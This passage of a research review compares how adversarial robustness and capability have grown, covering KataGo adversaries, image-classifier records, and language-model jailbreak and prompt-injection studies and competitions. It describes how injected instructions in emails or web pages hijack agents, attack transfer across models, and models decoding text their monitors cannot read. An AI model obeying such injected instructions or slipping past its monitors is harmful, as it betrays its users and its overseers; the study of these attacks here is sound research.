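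Attacks have also come to require more compute. Against the undefended KataGo, an adversary reached a 94% win rate at 4,096 visits after about 1,200 GPU-days of training, where a GPU-day is one V100 chip running for a day. Wang and colleagues estimated, by a rough extrapolation, that a 90% win rate against the May 2023 version would take about 10,000 GPU-days. A separately trained adversary beat the nine-round defender 81% of the time at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Yet attackers can reuse earlier work. The adversary that won 75% of games against the May 2024 version needed only 293 GPU-days of new training, on top of about 3,400 spent on its predecessors. The defences therefore increased the compute needed for an attack, but it remains far below what was needed to train KataGo.

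One could also object that the failures are narrow. Apart from the passing and gift attacks, which work much less well against heavy search, nearly all the successful adversaries rely on rings, which suggests one missing concept rather than a general inability to learn Go. But once an adversary wins by exploiting one weakness, its training puts little pressure on it to find another. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, KataGo's developer pointed out that there are a huge number of kinds of ring fight, and that the one an adversary ends up using is fairly arbitrary. Ring attacks may therefore be too varied to cover by example, even though people can describe them in one sentence.

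As in vision, the comparison with people is incomplete because nobody has run an equivalent attack on a human expert. The adversary played a million games against an opponent that never learned from its defeats, and could run a copy of that opponent to predict its replies. A professional would become suspicious after a few strange losses. We know that people avoid the blunders found in KataGo, but not whether a similar search would find blunders peculiar to people. Human experts certainly have weaknesses. ELF OpenGo won all 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30, though by playing better rather than by exploiting a single blind spot.

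Some human resistance may be accidental. Tseng and colleagues note that beginners often waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which can by chance remove the stones a trap depends on. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in an early, weak version of KataGo, which played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead. Their adversary won less often against this version as it learned to beat stronger ones.

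Changing how the training games are produced would help to separate the two remaining explanations. Tseng and colleagues suggest training Go programs against a varied population of opponents, as was done in StarCraft, and with methods designed to find a strategy nobody can exploit, as was done in the board game Stratego. These methods still use neural networks and gradient descent, so if a superhuman program trained this way withstood new adversaries, that would point to self-play as the cause. If it still failed on unfamiliar rings, the evidence that the learner itself is at fault would be much stronger.

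## How robustness has grown compared with capability

If adversarial vulnerability comes from too little capacity or data, it should have decreased as models grew. Trends alone can't show whether it has, because developers added defences and attackers found better methods over the same years. Image classifiers provide the clearest record, since researchers have attacked them with the same perturbation budgets for most of a decade.

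### Image classifiers since 2017

The usual starting point is the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Many later claims were too high. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, which they developed, and according to *Auto-ART* (2026) the original robustness figures for most of them were more than ten percentage points too high. The RobustBench leaderboard now reports AutoAttack results for its entries, so they can be compared. Mądry and colleagues used a weaker attack, so their figure is probably slightly too high.

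A network that Yair Carmon and colleagues trained in 2019 with extra unlabelled images scores 59.53% on RobustBench. By 2023 the record was 71.07%, helped by millions of synthetic training images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised it to 73.71% in 2024 (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*), and a method called MeanSparse reached 75.28% later that year. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) compared every RobustBench entry with the best undefended classifiers and found no entry newer than 2024.

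Progress on ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, started later and went faster. In October 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* reported a record of 38.61%. MeanSparse ranks first on RobustBench with 62.12%, but AdvXL, a 2024 project, reported 71%. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes the AdvXL model as having about a billion parameters and five billion training examples. That parameter count is about a tenth of the smallest size that Bubeck and Sellke's rough calculation called for.

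| Benchmark | Year | Defended network | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of undefended networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 45.8% | 87.3% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 59.5% | 89.7% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.7% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | MeanSparse | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
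| ImageNet | 2022 | Vision transformer (Swin-B) | 38.6% | 74.4% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet | 2024 | MeanSparse | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet | 2024 | AdvXL | 71% | 83.9% | 91.0% |

The last column gives the best undefended network of any design up to that year, except in the first row, where it gives the same design after standard training.

On CIFAR-10, robustness improved much more slowly than accuracy. Robust error fell from 54% to 25% in seven years, while ordinary error fell from 4.8% to 0.5% in three. On ImageNet, robustness has recently improved faster than accuracy. Robust error more than halved in about two years, but the best ordinary accuracy in Bunzel's list has not improved since 2022.

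Defended networks also lose less accuracy on ordinary pictures than they used to, but they still lose some. When Bunzel compared defended and undefended networks of the same design, the defended ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Harder label sets are still a problem. On CIFAR-100, the most robust entry classifies 75.1% of ordinary pictures and 44.8% of attacked ones correctly, while the best undefended network classifies 96.1% of ordinary pictures correctly.

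All of these records are for one kind of change at one budget. The MultiRobustBench benchmark tested sixteen defended models against nine kinds of attack at twenty strengths. *Auto-ART* reports that accuracy under the worst of these attacks was below random guessing. Progress since 2017 has therefore mostly been against the attacks that researchers trained their networks to resist.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

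Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much larger networks and more training data could improve robustness. They trained eight networks of one family, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They used seven image generators of different quality, which they measured by FID. This score compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is zero for a perfect match.

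They then fitted a formula to the results. With $N$ for the number of parameters, $D$ for the number of training pictures and $F$ for the FID, it can be written as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\epsilon}$$

where $L$ is a loss that combines performance on ordinary and attacked pictures, and the other letters are constants that the fit determines. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The last doesn't shrink with either. It is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and pictures, and better pictures reduce it only as far as $E$.

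The formula predicted the results for two generators left out of the fit. Bartoldson and colleagues also used it to find that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same computing power, was about one point more robust. Their own record used a larger network and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

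The researchers predict that robust accuracy will eventually level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Getting close to that level would require around $10^{30}$ operations, which they estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. They approximate training compute as $7{,}822 \times N \times D$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images, so $10^{30}$ operations would be enough to train a model with roughly ten trillion parameters on ten trillion images.

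This extrapolation goes nearly nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest network they trained, so the exact figure is not very reliable. It also assumes the same type of network and training method. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better algorithms and architectures more than scale. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues reached a similar view in a smaller concurrent study, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*.

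### People on the same attacked pictures

A ceiling of 90% would count against the shortage explanation if people could do better on the same pictures. To test this, the researchers took the 2,629 test pictures that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and later the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

The three people averaged about 64% on the attacked pictures, about 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the originals. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

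Some of the attacked pictures no longer showed their original class. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the raters made the same mistake, for example because the attack had made a horse look like another animal. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

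These 727 pictures aren't true adversarial examples, so they shouldn't count as failures of the network. Leaving them out raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. But the network also got 1,902 pictures wrong that people could mostly read, nearly three quarters of its errors. Invalid pictures therefore explain the predicted ceiling much better than the current gap.

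The human figure is rough because the raters worked on the study and also made some mistakes on the unaltered pictures, which are small and blurry. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not people. Still, the result fits Gaziv and colleagues' experiments with robust networks.

The scaling law partly supports Christiano's 2018 expectation that adversarial training would work with a large enough network and enough data. In the fit, robust accuracy keeps rising until it reaches about the human level. But he didn't say how much would be enough, and a critic could reasonably treat the need for $10^{30}$ operations on tiny pictures as evidence of a poor inductive bias, since a learner that preferred the right functions shouldn't need ten trillion examples to distinguish frogs from trucks. AdvXL's results on ImageNet make that reading less certain, because there a larger network and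 dataset brought a big gain with a feasible amount of compute.

### Larger language models without a defence

Text has no natural equivalent of 8/255, so researchers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page.

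In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) avoided the ambiguity of refusals by turning language models into classifiers. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and newer Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The tasks included recognising spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and deciding which of two words was longer. Automated attacks added text to the input without changing the correct answer.

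Among models not trained to resist attacks, larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On word length, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed more robust on film reviews but not on spam.

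The word-length result is the most telling because the right answer is indisputable. It depends on two words, and nothing the attacker adds can change it. The large models were accurate on ordinary inputs, but the added text misled them about as often as it misled the small ones. This is the same kind of failure seen in image classifiers.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computing power an attacker needs to jailbreak Qwen2.5 models. Increasing model size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters gave strong protection against an attack that needs a lot of computing power, but hardly any against one that needs little, which attackers will presumably prefer.

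### Larger language models with a defence

Howe and colleagues then trained the same classifiers on attacked examples, adding new ones in each round. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further training pushed it under 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in image classification.

Larger models learned the defence from fewer examples but used more computing power overall, because each example takes more computation to process. They also kept most of their robustness when the attacker's text moved from the end of the input to a point slightly earlier, while small models improved slowly or not at all. When the text moved to the beginning, no model's defence transferred reliably.

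Adversarial training was predicted to protect against little beyond the changes it covers. That prediction held for the larger shift and failed for the smaller one, at least in large models. Howe and colleagues suggest that defences may generalise further with scale. If they are right, part of what looks like a bad inductive bias in small models is a lack of capacity. The gain is still narrow, because the defence failed at the beginning of the input, whereas a person who had learned to ignore irrelevant text would ignore it anywhere.

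Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models that their developer had already trained for safety. Among these, each larger model resisted harmful requests better than the next smaller one. They attribute this to safety training working better on large models, which would explain why size helps so unevenly without it.

### More time to reason

Developers can also let a language model use more computing power after training, by having a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this made two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They gave the models no extra training against the attacks.

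In one set of tests, the models did arithmetic with instructions to ignore an accompanying passage, which was written to elicit a particular wrong answer. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of any given length, success fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened when a web page contained instructions meant to hijack a search for information. In some tests success rose at first, apparently because a model needs to reason a little before it can follow the attacker's pattern.

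Human testers also found o1-preview harder to break when it reasoned more. Forty testers attacked it at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they were facing. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The improvement wasn't steady, as the three levels in between each took about 16. When testers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

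Reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. An automated attacker that could rephrase a request succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the test than to the model, since a request with its harmful purpose removed may no longer break the developer's rules. They also found prompts that made o1-mini reason less, which left it more vulnerable to attack.

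*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) later found that reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but that more reasoning made them less robust when attackers could see the intermediate steps.

Extra reasoning made attacks succeed less often but did not stop them, just as extra search reduced KataGo's losses without ending them. This partly answers Wei Dai's objection to adversarial training, because nobody had to specify in advance which changes an attacker could make. But the clearest gains came on tasks with complete and unambiguous rules, so a person still had to supply a specification in the form of those rules.

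### What the public competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025 in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 leading models for $171,800 in prizes. The models acted as agents, using tools such as databases and shopping sites in 44 simulated jobs with explicit rules. More than 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts got a model to break its rules, and every model failed on every type of forbidden behaviour.

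The organisers then picked the best attacks and ran them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. One attempt broke between 20% and 60% of the rules, depending on the model. Ten attempts broke close to 100% of the rules for most models.

Robustness was only weakly related to model size. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but was not proportionally harder to attack. Reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and barely helped o3-mini. Zaremba and colleagues had measured a stronger effect.

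A later competition tested only prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios they tried, and against Opus in 13 of them.

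In both competitions, the organisers compared robustness with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In the later one, more capable models were slightly less vulnerable, but the correlation of −0.31 could easily be due to chance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found in a similar analysis of the 2025 data that capability explained about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

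Comparisons across companies can't isolate the effect of scale, because each company trains its models differently. Within the Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often against more capable models, as Howe and colleagues' results would suggest. The success rate was 1.3% against Haiku, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

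The attacks also transferred between models. Those that broke Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models in the competition, while those that broke the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, with small changes, succeeded against nine models in 21 scenarios. As with image classifiers, shared failures suggest a shared cause. The obvious candidate is how developers train models to follow instructions, since each model has to treat some text as instructions and other text only as information.

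### Whether attackers keep pace

A defence can improve every year and still lose ground if attacks improve faster. Howe and colleagues measured this directly for their classifiers. They calculated how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, and how this grows with the computing power spent on adversarial training. Roughly,

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

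If $s$ is 1, doubling the defence forces the attacker to double the attack as well. The measured $s$ was below 1 at every model size. With $s = 0.5$, for example, a defender would have to quadruple the defence to make an attacker double the attack.

However, larger models started from a better position, and the curves kept shifting in the defender's favour as size increased. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility, not a forecast. Their main data come from Pythia on the spam task, against one automated attack.

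The best measure of robustness for commercial systems is how long experts need to break their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. The Institute's testers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests in that area. They needed ten minutes to break the earlier system with a publicly known method. The later one took them more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new method.

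That is a large improvement in half a year, but the testers still succeeded, as they have with every system they have tried. Progress was also uneven. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the gains to companies' investment in specific defences, such as separate programs that monitor for harmful conversations, and said his team's attacks had become more sophisticated with each advance. "I think, in fact, we're a long way from cracking it," he said.

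Developers' own figures from 2026 show both large gains and remaining weaknesses. According to VentureBeat's report on the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, prompt injections failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been far more resistant than others.

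By June, attackers who adapted to the model succeeded in 0.41% of coding tests against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic reported that the closely related Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. But Anthropic also reported that its successor, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

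An outside test had similarly mixed results. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with automated jailbreaks for 7,826 harmful goals. Both models resisted most attacks, but the study found more remaining weaknesses than average rates suggest.

### Capability over the same period

AI capability has grown quickly in mathematics. When Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

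Practical skills also improved. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could complete hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, as of February 2026 the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

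Nobody has run a single robustness test over the same fourteen months, so we can't plot a comparable trend for robustness. The CIFAR-10 robustness record did not improve, but that may reflect where researchers put their effort as much as how hard the problem is. Resistance to prompt injection improved quickly at some companies. Examples include a fivefold drop in successful attacks between two models and a fortyfold rise in the effort needed for an attack.

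The percentages also measure different things, so a failure rate that would be excellent in mathematics can mean poor security. A mathematics score is an average over fixed problems, while an attacker chooses the input and can try again. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the competition's figure for Opus 4.5, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

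The evidence better supports a contrast in what drives each improvement. Nearly every new generation of models has been more capable across many skills at once, while robustness has improved mainly where a developer worked on it, often for one kind of attack or one kind of harm. The UK AI Security Institute says it has seen no strong evidence that more capable systems are harder to attack when their defences are the same. More capable systems may sometimes be easier to attack, for example if the model can decode text that the program monitoring it cannot.

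This pattern fits both the average-error explanation and the inductive-bias explanation, so the trend data don't favor either one. But they are evidence that scale alone won't remove adversarial vulnerability.

### Failed refusals and wrong concepts

A jailbreak differs from an image misclassification because the jailbroken model may have understood the request it should have refused, whereas a classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon has got the content of the picture wrong. Developers typically add refusals late in training, with far less data than they use to teach the model about the world. A jailbreak may therefore exploit weakly trained refusal behaviour rather than a flaw in the model's concepts.

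The thirtyfold difference that Davies found within a single model is easier to explain by the company's heavier protection of one area. The model is unlikely to grasp what a biological weapon is thirty times better than it grasps other kinds of harm. Part of the protection also comes from monitoring programs outside the model, so a longer time to jailbreak doesn't necessarily mean that the model itself has learned anything better.

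It is also often unclear what counts as a failure. Zaremba and colleagues found that even human graders struggled to agree on whether some answers broke the rules. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

Prompt injection is an intermediate case. An agent that obeys a sentence in a stranger's email may understand every word of it. The agent may have the wrong concept of whose instructions count, or it may have the right concept but not have been trained to act on it, and success rates don't show which.

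The classifiers of Howe and colleagues are better evidence on whether the learning paradigm is misspecified than the larger, better-known competitions, because their task has a fixed right answer. A model that compares two words correctly until someone adds irrelevant text has not learned the comparison its designers intended. Adversarial training fixed much of this problem without changing the type of model or the optimiser, but the fix did not work when the irrelevant text was moved to the front.
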